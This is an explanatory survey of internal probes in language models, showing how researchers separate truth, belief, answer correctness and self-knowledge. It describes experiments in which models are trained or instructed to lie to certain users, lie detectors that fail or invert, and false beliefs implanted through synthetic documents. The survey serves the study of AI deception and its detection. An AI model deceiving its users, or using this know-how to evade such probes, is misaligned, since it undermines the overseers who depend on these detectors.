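# What Internal Probes Measure: Answer Correctness, Belief and Self-Knowledge in Language Models

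## What probes are and the four things they are said to read

A probe is a small classifier that takes the internal numbers of a language model as input and predicts some property from them, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence, the sentiment of a review or the truth of a claim. Researchers train probes because a model's output is a poor guide to what the model computed internally. When a chatbot states a falsehood, the text alone does not show whether the model lacked the fact or had it and produced something else. Since 2022, researchers have looked for the answer inside the model and have announced probes for truth, belief, knowledge, confidence and lying. These are different properties, so a probe that predicts one well can be useless for another, and a probe's name does not establish which one it measures.

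### Activations and the fitting of a probe

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. As *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains, the model turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes it through a long series of computations called layers. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's vector to assign a probability to every possible next token.

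An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studied two models, including Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. In that model, a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers. An activation can reflect only its own token and the ones before it, so in "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the activation at "Canberra" cannot reflect the word "Australia". Researchers therefore usually read the activation at the last token of a statement, question or answer.

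To fit a linear probe, a researcher collects many activations h and labels each one y = 1 if the property is present or y = 0 if it is absent. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, which gives the score w·h + b. Fitting leaves the language model unchanged and chooses w and b so that examples labeled 1 score higher than examples labeled 0. The usual method, logistic regression, converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts w and b until these numbers match the labels as closely as possible.

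A simpler method needs no adjusting. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) average the activations for questions that a model answers correctly, then subtract the average for questions it gets wrong to get w. They then measure how far a new activation lies along that direction from the midpoint of the two averages. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for correct answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. The direction is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A new activation of (2.5, 4) lies half a unit to the "correct" side, and its unusual second number makes no difference. This method may need very little data, since *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes a direction computed from fifty labelled examples.

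A probe has thousands of adjustable weights and can match the labels of a small training set by chance, so it should be judged on examples that weren't used to fit it. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, only for choosing which layer to read. They divided the rest into five parts, fitted the probe on four and tested it on the fifth. Picking the best of many layers on the test data would inflate the score.

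*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares linear probes with the pattern classifiers that neuroscientists use to decode what a person is perceiving or thinking about from functional MRI. It points out that researchers have exact access to every artificial neuron, which no scanner offers for a brain. Even with exact access, probe results can be hard to interpret. If every true sentence in a collection were shorter than every false one, a probe that read length would pass the held-out test perfectly. A property that varies with the intended label like this is called a confound. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) makes the general point that successful decoding does not identify the variable a probe exploits.

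### AUROC and calibration

The most common measure of a probe's success is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer scores higher in five of them (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5. An AUROC of 0 is complete inversion, where the probe scores every correct answer below every wrong one. Such a probe still separates the two groups perfectly, but with the sign reversed.

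AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no cut-off between "yes" and "no", but it also doesn't show whether a score of 0.7 means anything as a probability. Calibration measures that. A predictor is well calibrated if, for instance, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives a 70 per cent chance of being right are right. Dividing all five scores in the example by ten leaves the AUROC at 5/6 but ruins the calibration, because each answer now has a supposed chance of 9 per cent or less of being right, while more than half of them are right.

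*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) measures calibration by sorting predictions into ten groups of equal size and averaging the gap between each group's mean prediction and the share of its predictions that came true. It also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which penalises both bad ordering and bad calibration. Lower Brier scores are better, and a predictor that always gave 0.5 would get 0.25. The five original scores get 0.17 and the shrunken ones 0.52. A good AUROC is enough for deciding which answers to check first, but a rule such as "send every answer below 50 per cent to a human" also needs good calibration.

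### Where the competing claims come from

Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to know whether a model can predict which questions it will answer correctly. They sampled thirty answers to each question, graded them, then added an output to the model and trained it to predict the share that were correct. They called this prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know". Strictly speaking, this was more than a probe, because they retrained the whole model along with the new output, which let its activations change to suit the task.

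Later in 2022, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues set out to recover what models know, "distinct from what they say". They fitted a linear probe without labels. They made two versions of each question, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and searched for a projection of the activations that gave the two versions probabilities adding up to one. A further term in the fitting ruled out the trivial solution of giving 0.5 to everything. The idea is that truth satisfies this constraint and few other features inside a model do. To test whether the projection had captured knowledge, they compared its outputs with the accepted answers in standard datasets.

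Azaria and Mitchell introduced the vocabulary of lying. They recorded activations while a model read sentences such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", or the same sentence with 34 instead of 1, and trained a small neural network on the activations to tell true sentences from false ones. They expected the activations to contain this information because a model needs it to predict text. For example, a text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to describe an old misconception. They described the network as detecting what the model "believes", but its labels recorded whether each sentence was true, mostly according to reference tables, and not whether the model believed it. Their explanations of why models produce falsehoods also describe error rather than deceit. A model that has begun a sentence with "Pluto is the smallest" must continue it even if the likely continuations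 are false, and random sampling can select a wrong word.

All three projects used accepted facts as the standard, and the researchers chose the words "know", "latent knowledge" and "lying". Kadavath and colleagues distinguished truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge and non-deceptiveness as parts of honesty, but said they were not offering a precise taxonomy. Later work has often blurred these distinctions.

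### Four quantities, defined by how researchers label them

A probe learns to predict its labels, so the clearest definition of what it is supposed to read specifies what the labels record, where they come from and when the researcher reads the activation.

Truth of the input is whether a statement the model reads is true. Reference works or human annotators supply the label, so "Ice sinks in water" is labeled "false" whichever model reads it. The researcher takes the activation at the end of the statement. Azaria and Mitchell used labels of this kind. The early statement probes failed some simple tests of whether they tracked truth.

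Answer correctness is whether the answer that the model gives, or is about to give, matches the accepted answer. A grader labels each answer by comparing it with an answer key. Each label applies to one question and one model, because different models fail on different questions. The activation can come from before or after the answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues read it at the last token of the question, so their probe predicts whether the model will answer correctly before it starts answering. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reads activations at several positions, including the end of the prompt, the last token of the answer and the first token after it.

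When a model picks its words partly at random, it can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, which complicates forecasting whether it will be right. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore sample 32 answers to each question and fit the probe to the share that are correct, so a question with 47 per cent correct answers has a target of 0.47. They describe the probe as representing the model's "uncertainty", although its labels record only how often the model answers correctly. A model can be uncertain and still often be right. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100, where a model that picked numbers blindly would be right about three times in four.

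Some probes described as measuring "correctness" come close to measuring whether the input is true. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one, and the probe reads the last token of the combined question and answer. The incorrect answer comes from the model's own output where possible, but the correct one need not. A probe trained this way classifies an answer it is given rather than predicting what the model will do.

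Belief is what the model treats as true, whether or not it is true and whether or not the model says it. Researchers therefore take the label from the model's own answers, not from an answer key, and collect those answers under conditions that give the model no reason to say anything else. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, ask about each proposition three times in neutral terms and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the answers conflict, they record "no belief". von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, define default belief as a position the model states consistently as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, and check it with five sampled responses. The label thus comes from one conversation and the activation from another, in which the model is under pressure or playing a role.

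Whether consistent answers amount to belief is disputed. Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal mechanism by which the model tags a sentence as true or false and uses the tag to work out what to output. They set four conditions. The tag should be accurate on matters where the model ought to be right. It should be coherent, so that negating a sentence reverses the tag but rephrasing the sentence does not. The same way of decoding the tag should work across subjects, and the model should actually use it. No single condition is sufficient. For instance, a tag that tracked "most Westerners believe this" instead of truth would pass many tests of coherence. Some object that a system built only to predict the next word cannot believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans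 came to track the truth, at least some of the time, as a by-product.

The internal standard is more demanding than the behavioural one and much harder to use for labelling thousands of examples, which is presumably why experimenters rely on repeated questioning. Repeated questioning still leaves doubt about whether the model answered honestly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples that researchers can confidently label as honest or deceptive.

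Self-knowledge is information a model has about its own reliability that an outside observer of the same text lacks. It has no label of its own, so the researcher grades answers as for answer correctness and then measures how much better the model's activations predict those grades than the observer can. The activations usually come from before the answer, and the observer must see the same text. The observer can be a classifier that sees only the question's wording or, in the most direct test, a probe on a different model's activations. Without this comparison, a probe may be detecting how hard the question is. Kadavath and colleagues raised this worry about P(IK) in a footnote, saying the model might be learning "how hard is this question in general?" Self-knowledge also differs from stated confidence, the probability of being right that a model reports in words or numbers, because a model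 could have the information without reporting it.

### "What is the capital of Australia?"

The accepted answer is Canberra, and Sydney is a common mistake. A model may believe either city is Australia's capital, and it may name either one in its answer.

| Model holds | Model says | Answer correct? | Belief accurate? | Says what it holds? | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes | Yes | Honest and right |
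| Sydney | Sydney | No | No | Yes | Honest error |
| Canberra | Sydney | No | Yes | No | Lie |
| Sydney | Canberra, meaning to mislead | Yes | No | No | Insincere but correct |

A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, and an honest error is a false assertion that the speaker believes to be true. Answer correctness doesn't distinguish them. If a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the grader marks the answer wrong whether the model believes it or believes the capital is Canberra. More careful grading would not help, because the difference is in what the model believes. Ren and colleagues therefore use an honesty score, which compares the model's statement with its belief, and an accuracy score, which compares its belief with the facts. A model that believes the answer is Canberra but says Sydney is accurate and dishonest by these measures.

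A model that believes Sydney is Australia's capital but says Canberra in order to mislead gives a correct answer insincerely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) discusses a similar case from Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall". A prisoner under interrogation says that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing him to be elsewhere, and the comrade turns out to be there. On the traditional definition the prisoner lied, since lying requires only that he tell someone something he believes is false, intending them to believe it. The dictionary definition, and some philosophers, also require the statement to be false, and on that view he only tried to lie. The prisoner and the model are insincere on either definition, but a correctness probe would still classify the model's answer as correct.

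Definitions of lying in the probe literature also differ on whether a lie requires an intent to deceive. Ren and colleagues require it and try to build it into their scenarios. Von Klinski and colleagues don't, and count as a lie anything that contradicts the assistant's default belief, even when the model has been told to play a flat-earther. They do this for the practical reason that the user sees the same false content whatever produced it.

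How well correctness can stand in for sincerity depends on the mix of cases. Suppose that all four cases are equally common and that a probe detects correctness perfectly. If we use it to detect insincerity by flagging wrong answers, it flags one honest answer and one insincere answer and passes one of each, so its AUROC is 0.5, counting ties as half. If we remove the two cases in which the model believes the answer is Sydney, the same probe's AUROC rises to 1. Von Klinski and colleagues remove such cases with good reason, because they want to test whether a probe can recover knowledge that the model demonstrably has. In the remaining cases, every statement that contradicts the model's default belief is also false, so a perfect correctness probe would give the same results as a perfect lie detector.

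## Which comparisons can tell the quantities apart

Fitting a probe uses only activations and labels. If two quantities have the same value on every training example, labelling the examples by either one produces the same probe. The training data then give no more reason to call it a truth probe than to name it after the other quantity. Only examples on which the quantities differ can show which one the probe tracks.

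Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". In Alice's examples, the correct answer is also the one the model is about to give, so a probe trained on them could be detecting either. The researchers then tested the probes on Bob's examples, where the two differ. Probes in the middle layers usually followed the correct answer, but those in later layers were less predictable.

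### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to show how the ambiguity affects a probe's score. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with a single letter, and the code for which letter means 0 and which means 1 changes with each prompt, so neither value is tied to a particular letter.

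Each trial has a truth label, which is the bit itself, and a prescribed-answer label, which is the value the model should report. If the bit is 1, the truth label is 1, and the prescribed-answer label is 1 for an ally and 0 for a rival. A probe fitted only on ally trials therefore gets the same labels whether the researcher wants it to measure truth or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement "perfect aliasing".

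The effect on rival trials follows from the definition of AUROC. Take any probe fitted on ally trials and use it to score the rival trials. Its AUROC for truth is the chance that a random trial with bit 1 scores higher than a random trial with bit 0, counting ties as half. For a rival, the prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the bit is 0, so the AUROC for the prescribed answer is the chance that the trial with bit 0 scores higher. In every such pair, one trial scores higher or the two tie, so the two chances add up to one:

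AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

This holds for any scores. Jayabahu found no deviation beyond rounding error in 751 combinations of layer and experiment, but that only confirms that the code works. An AUROC of 0.1 for truth is thus the same result as an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer. A probe that tracks the prescribed answer would score 0.1 for truth even if the truth were still perfectly readable, so that score doesn't show that the model has learned to hide the truth.

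Jayabahu produced this situation in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, by rewarding true answers to allies and false answers to rivals with reinforcement learning. After training, the model answered falsely on every rival trial. Probes fitted on ally trials, reading the final layer just before the answer, averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials across three training runs. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together, with truth as the label, scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations, so the bit was still present despite the near-zero score. As in the experiment with Alice and Bob, the result depended on the layer. The probes fitted on ally trials ranked rival trials correctly at some earlier layers and inverted the ranking only at later ones.

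Perfect aliasing does not always make a probe invert. Two other models trained on the same game learned to answer allies truthfully and to give every rival the same value, regardless of the bit. Probes fitted on these models' ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials. Jayabahu could not have predicted from ally trials alone which models' probes would invert.

Reversing the sign of an inverted probe would make it rank rival trials correctly but ally trials backwards, so using it would require knowing in advance whom the model was deceiving. The aim of mixed fitting is to find a single direction that works for both. However, Jayabahu did not keep the held-out scores for ally trials, so the published results show that the mixed probes work on rivals but do not show that one probe works on both groups.

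### What a perfect score leaves open

The mixed probes saw labelled rival trials, which the ally-fitted probes did not, and trained on about 700 examples instead of about 350. Jayabahu ran no comparison with equal numbers of examples, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Mixed fitting also requires labelled examples of deception, and someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may have none.

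A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may have read a copy of the prompt rather than something the model worked out. Jayabahu therefore made a version in which the model must infer the bit from two quantities and a rule, such as "the bit is 1 if queue P is holding fewer items than queue Q". In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, mixed probes stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas the stated bit was already readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying. But none of the models deceived reliably in this version, and three attempts to train one to do so failed, so the full contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 was found only when the prompt states the bit.

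A perfect score also does not show that the model uses the information. Jayabahu tested this by steering, or adding a direction to the model's activations while it runs and checking whether its answers change. Adding the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful in the reward-trained Gemma model. In the instructed model, the ally-fitted direction changed answers much more than the mixed one did, although it detected truth less accurately.

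However, a failure to steer is weak evidence that a model ignores the information. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The direction that best detected a property was not the one that best changed the model's behaviour, and steering worked better with directions closer to the difference between the two class averages in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property. A probe can therefore find information that the model uses and still give a poor direction for changing the model's behaviour. Jayabahu accordingly claims that a linear probe can recover the bit, which is weaker than claiming that the model believes it or acts on it.

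### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers often compare probe scores across prompts, training stages or models, and must decide whether to fit a new probe each time. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen versions of the instruction about rivals, ranging from a hint that revealing the value might be unwise to an order to always lie. Jayabahu fitted one probe on the ally trials from a reference version and kept it frozen. For each of the other fourteen versions, Jayabahu scored the rival trials with this frozen probe and with a new probe fitted on that version's ally trials.

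The frozen probe's AUROC for truth stayed between 0.875 and 1.000 across wordings, while the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. From the refitted scores alone, one might conclude that some wordings flipped the model's representation of truth. The gap was largest for one version, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials and activations. Both probes had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the usual validation did not reveal the problem. The model lied to rivals equally often under two versions, on about 80 per cent of trials, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 on one and 0.080 on the other.

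Since the activations were the same for both probes, the gap between 0.080 and 0.986 comes from how the probes were fitted. Ally trials do not distinguish between the two readings, so a modest change in the training data may switch a refitted probe from one to the other. But a frozen probe can fail when the task changes even if the activations still contain the information. In the reward-trained Gemma model, mixed probes frozen on the stated bit fell as low as 0.282 on the inferred bit, while refitted probes reached 1.000. A drop in a frozen probe's score shows that the old direction no longer works, and a refitted probe can then show whether another direction does. Jayabahu recommends reporting both scores.

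### From perfect to partial agreement

Outside a game, two labels usually agree on most examples but not all. Researchers train many deception probes to distinguish prompts with an honest instruction from prompts with a deceptive one, hoping the probes will detect lying. Jayabahu calculates how often the type of instruction matches whether the model lied, assuming that half the prompts are of each kind and that the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. If the model lies at rate d₁ under the honest instruction and d₂ under the deceptive one, the agreement rate is ½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]. One Llama model lied on 11.8 per cent of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8 per cent under the deceptive one, which gives 78.5 per cent agreement. If a model always obeyed, the labels would agree on every trial, and the data could not show whether a probe detects lies or instructions.

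Belief and truth coincide in much the same way, because a capable model is right about most of what researchers ask it. Suppose a model has a stable view on each of 1,000 claims and is right about 900 of them. A pure belief probe, which reports the model's view without error, would match the truth labels on those 900 claims, giving it 90 per cent accuracy. Most researchers would call it a good truth probe.

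| Invented example | All 1,000 claims | 900 held rightly | 100 misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief probe, scored for truth | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Belief probe, scored for belief | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Truth probe with 10% random errors, scored for truth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first and third rows have the same overall score, so the two probes can be distinguished only by their results on the misconceptions. There, the belief probe gets every claim wrong when scored against the truth labels and every claim right when scored against the belief labels. The misconceptions serve the same purpose as the rival trials, because the belief label for a misconception is the opposite of its truth label.

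A probe trained on truth labels may not track truth, even if the misconceptions are in its training set. The probe can learn to classify them correctly only if the activations contain some sign that the claims are false, which is unlikely for claims the model consistently gets wrong. If a probe did classify such claims correctly, either the activations would contain knowledge that never appears in the model's answers, or the probe would be detecting something else, such as the typical wording of popular myths.

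Leaving out the misconceptions is worse, because the model's view and the facts then match again on every remaining item. The filtering that von Klinski and colleagues use has this effect, so the remaining data cannot be used to tell whether a probe follows the model's view or the facts.

### Evidence from real errors

Real models make errors that resemble these misconceptions. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divided the wrong answers of two models by whether each answer depended on what the model had learned about the question's subject. They blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The wrong answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, for example, draws on a strong learned association between him and the city, whereas a birthplace given for someone the model has learned nothing about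 has no such basis.

For Llama 3 8B, existing detection methods had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 when distinguishing correct answers from errors not based on an association, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors based on one. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, whether or not what it recalls is true. Errors based on an association made up about 16 per cent of the wrong answers, so a detector could miss many of them and still have a respectable overall score. However, the experiment took only one answer to each question, and an error based on an association may not be a view the model would repeat.

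*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* tests the conflict more directly by crossing correctness with the model's own verdict. Four models answered each question eight times, and one right and one wrong answer were kept wherever both occurred. Each model was asked in a separate turn whether it believed the answer was correct, and only confident verdicts counted. The decisive cases are right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. A direction computed from correctness labels in one subject (mathematics or films) was tested on these cases in the other. In all eight tests, it ranked the wrong but endorsed answers above the right but rejected ones. Its AUROCs were 0.567 to 0.874 for endorsement and therefore, by the sum-to-one rule, 0.126 to 0.433 for correctness.

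This is good evidence that a probe trained on correctness labels can follow the model's judgement. It is not quite evidence about stable misconceptions, because the model answered each test question correctly only some of the time.

Researchers can also train misconceptions into a model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with a false claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One such claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. The trained models often used the false claims in related tasks and defended them when challenged. Tests with linear probes suggested that the models often represented these claims much as they represented genuine knowledge. Claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were more fragile, and the models represented them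 differently from genuine knowledge.

Implanted claims allow a cleaner comparison because a researcher can show the model the same sentence before and after the training. The training changes the model's view of the sentence, but the sentence stays false, so a change in its truth cannot explain a rise in a frozen probe's score. The training could also have changed the activations in other ways, so the comparison needs claims that the new documents never mention.

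"Belief" is ambiguous if a model's view changes between when it answers and when it is later asked about the same fact. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) collected wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separately. For example, it answered "Hillary Clinton" when asked for a politician born in New York City, but gave a different birthplace for her in a separate conversation. Probes trained on true and false answers from other datasets were poor at telling these wrong answers from right ones, but much better at predicting whether the model would retract its answer. Pushing activations towards the probe's "incorrect" side made the models retract over 70 per cent of the time. The probes thus appear to track a momentary assessment that differs from the answer the model gives in a separate conversation, so a belief label based only on separate questions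 would count them as failures.

### A crossed design

A full test would vary the model's view, its reply and its instructions independently. The design below combines elements of these experiments, but nobody has yet run it in this form. The researcher asks the model yes-or-no questions such as "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and reads the activation at the end of the reply.

The first step is to sort the claims by how consistently the model repeats them. Sadeghi and Becker take the model's single most probable answer and five random samples. If none of the six is correct, they call the error confident when at least four samples repeat the first answer and uncertain when at most two do. Steering three models towards "unknown" made them decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on uncertain errors, but only 2 to 5 points more often on confident ones. Like the repeated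 questions that Ren and colleagues use, this sorting measures consistency rather than sincerity.

In the table, the model holds each stable claim to be true, rightly in the first four rows and wrongly in the next four. In the last four rows the claim is true but the model has no settled view. "Asserts" means that the reply is yes and "denies" that it is no. The five columns on the right give the score that a pure probe for each quantity should produce:

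- Truth is whether the claim in the question is true, whatever the reply.
- Belief is whether the model holds the claim to be true.
- Correctness is whether the reply is right.
- Likelihood is whether the model was likely to give that reply in that context, assuming that it usually follows instructions.
- Compliance is whether the reply is the one the task prescribes according to the answer key, as in Jayabahu's game.

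| Model's view | Told to answer falsely? | Reply | Truth | Belief | Correctness | Likelihood | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, right | No | Asserts | High | High | High | High | High |
| Stable, right | No | Denies | High | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Stable, right | Yes | Asserts | High | High | High | Low | Low |
| Stable, right | Yes | Denies | High | High | Low | High | High |
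| Stable, wrong | No | Asserts | Low | High | Low | High | Low |
| Stable, wrong | No | Denies | Low | High | High | Low | High |
| Stable, wrong | Yes | Asserts | Low | High | Low | Low | High |
| Stable, wrong | Yes | Denies | Low | High | High | High | Low |
| Unstable | No | Asserts | High | Middling | High | Middling | High |
| Unstable | No | Denies | High | Middling | Low | Middling | Low |
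| Unstable | Yes | Asserts | High | Middling | High | Middling | Low |
| Unstable | Yes | Denies | High | Middling | Low | Middling | High |

The experiment also needs claims that the model believes are false, because otherwise the belief column would never be low. For those claims, every high and low entry in the stable rows reverses. If an unstable claim is false, the entries for truth, correctness and compliance reverse.

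All five quantities are high in the first row and low in the opposite case, where the model asserts a false claim it knows to be false. A dataset of well-known facts and obvious falsehoods contains only these two cases, so a probe could separate them perfectly by tracking any one of the five. Likelihood is a particular worry because true statements about familiar subjects are usually also more probable text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

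The denied rows separate belief from correctness, because the reply changes while the model's view of the claim does not. The stable errors separate belief from truth. They also separate likelihood from compliance, because a model that is mistaken about the facts will accidentally give the true answer when it tries to answer falsely as instructed. If the researcher judged compliance by the model's beliefs instead of the answer key, the likelihood and compliance columns would be identical in all the stable rows. The researcher would then need replies that obey the instruction in improbable wording to separate the two.

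A lie detector has no column of its own because lying depends on both the model's belief and its reply. In the stable rows, it should fire whenever the model denies a claim it believes. Without an instruction to answer falsely, these denials are also the unlikely replies, so a probe for surprising text could be mistaken for a lie detector. The instruction makes the denials likely, so adding it can tell the two probes apart.

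One existing dataset covers some of the instructed rows. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, placed written true and false statements after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". They labelled the true statements as lies because those break the instruction. With these labels, a pure truth probe would have an AUROC of 0 and a pure compliance probe an AUROC of 1. Probes trained on ordinary factual statements scored about 0.55 in Llama 3.3 70B, so neither description fits them. A probe trained on the inverted examples scored about 0.28 on ordinary factual statements.

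A single probe trained on all the datasets together scored high on every one, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence for a general truth direction. On the ordinary and inverted statements, however, the labels match compliance throughout, with the prescribed statement true in the first set and false in the second. A compliance probe would therefore also succeed on those two sets. Their dataset of sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user, is a different test. Role-play prompts, such as those of von Klinski and colleagues, can also supply examples for the instructed rows.

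*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a probe may return 0.5 either because the model is uncertain or because the probe cannot tell the classes apart, so middling scores on the unstable rows need careful interpretation. The stable rows serve as the control, because a belief probe should give clear scores on them and middling scores only on unstable claims, whereas a weak probe gives middling scores on both.

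Filling all twelve rows is hard, since a model rarely denies what it believes unless it has a reason to, and an obedient model rarely ignores an instruction. Researchers can produce as many examples as they want by writing the replies themselves and having the model read them, but a probe that works on those replies may fail on answers the model chose. Sampling many replies from the model avoids that problem but leaves some rows with few examples. If two labels agree on 95 per cent of trials, a researcher needs about 500 trials to expect 25 on which they differ. At 99 per cent agreement, the researcher needs about 2,500.

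### Two comparisons for self-knowledge

The crossed design does not show whether a probe that predicts correctness has information about the model itself or only about how hard the question is. For example, a model might answer an easy question and a hard question ten times each, getting nine answers right on the easy one and one right on the hard one. A probe that reads only difficulty gives every answer to the easy question the same high score and every answer to the hard question the same low score. Its AUROC is 0.90 across all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question, because right and wrong answers to the same question get the same score.

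Comparing several answers to one question therefore holds difficulty constant. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and added the accepted answer if it was not among them. For each question, it calculated the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which a scoring method ranked the right answer higher. It took the wrong answers from the model's own output because names chosen at random would often be obviously wrong, and any method could then rank them correctly, including one based only on likelihood.

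A linear probe on the activations ranked answers better than every method based on the model's output probabilities, with an average relative advantage of 40 per cent across three models. The advantage was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama. The activations therefore contained information about particular answers that the output probabilities did not show. Another model might have found the same information in the text, but the experiment did not test this because it compared only methods that used each model's own activations or output probabilities.

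This comparison also works only after the model has answered. At the end of the question, the activation is the same whichever answer the model then samples, so a probe there gives every answer the same score. For predictions made before the answer, the researcher needs an observer that reads the same question.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, train two probes to predict whether a target model will answer correctly, one on the target's own activations and the other on a second model's. The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematical ones. A probe that measured the second model's chance of success would therefore also predict the target's success quite well, which could hide a real advantage of using the target's own activations.

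Ashuach and colleagues respond by training on all the questions and testing separately on those where one model is right and the other wrong. On these questions the two correctness labels are opposites, so the sum-to-one rule applies again. If the observer's probe has partly learned to read the observer's own success, it will score below chance, and the target's probe could beat it with a chance score of 0.5. The target's result therefore counts as evidence of self-knowledge only if its probe beats both chance and the observer's probe on these questions.

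## Tests on written true and false statements

In the earliest experiments on truth, researchers give the model a complete statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", without asking for a reply. They then train a probe to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. For simple facts, labels based on truth are nearly the same as labels based on what the model believes, so evidence about what the probe tracks comes mainly from testing it on statements unlike its training examples.

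Researchers usually write each dataset from one template, filling in a city and a country, or a Spanish word and its translation. This keeps the true and false sentences alike in length and structure, but a probe fitted on cities might learn a pattern that holds only for cities. To check for this, researchers usually test transfer by freezing the probe and scoring it on a different dataset.

### The first supervised probes

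Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on every topic but one and tested them on the topic left out, to see whether they transferred between subjects. The probes did well, but the sentences contained no negations and some were confusing. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote simpler statements that the models very likely knew to be true or false, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" (false) and "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" (true). They used three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

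To decide which activations to read, Marks and Tegmark gave the model a prompt that ended by asking whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true. They then replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, and measured how far each replacement moved the model towards answering "TRUE". Three groups of activations affected the answer: those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement and its full stop, and those just before the answer. They read the activations at the end of the statement, which come before the model prepares a reply.

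They fitted probes using three methods: logistic regression, the difference between the two class averages (which they call mass-mean probing), and contrast-consistent search, the label-free method of Burns and colleagues. In the 13B and 70B models, all three kinds of probe, when fitted on number comparisons, classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translations correctly. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the published probes with a classifier fitted only to the words of the same training sentences. The words-only classifier scored 49 per cent on the translations and the published probes 97 per cent, so shared wording cannot explain the transfer.

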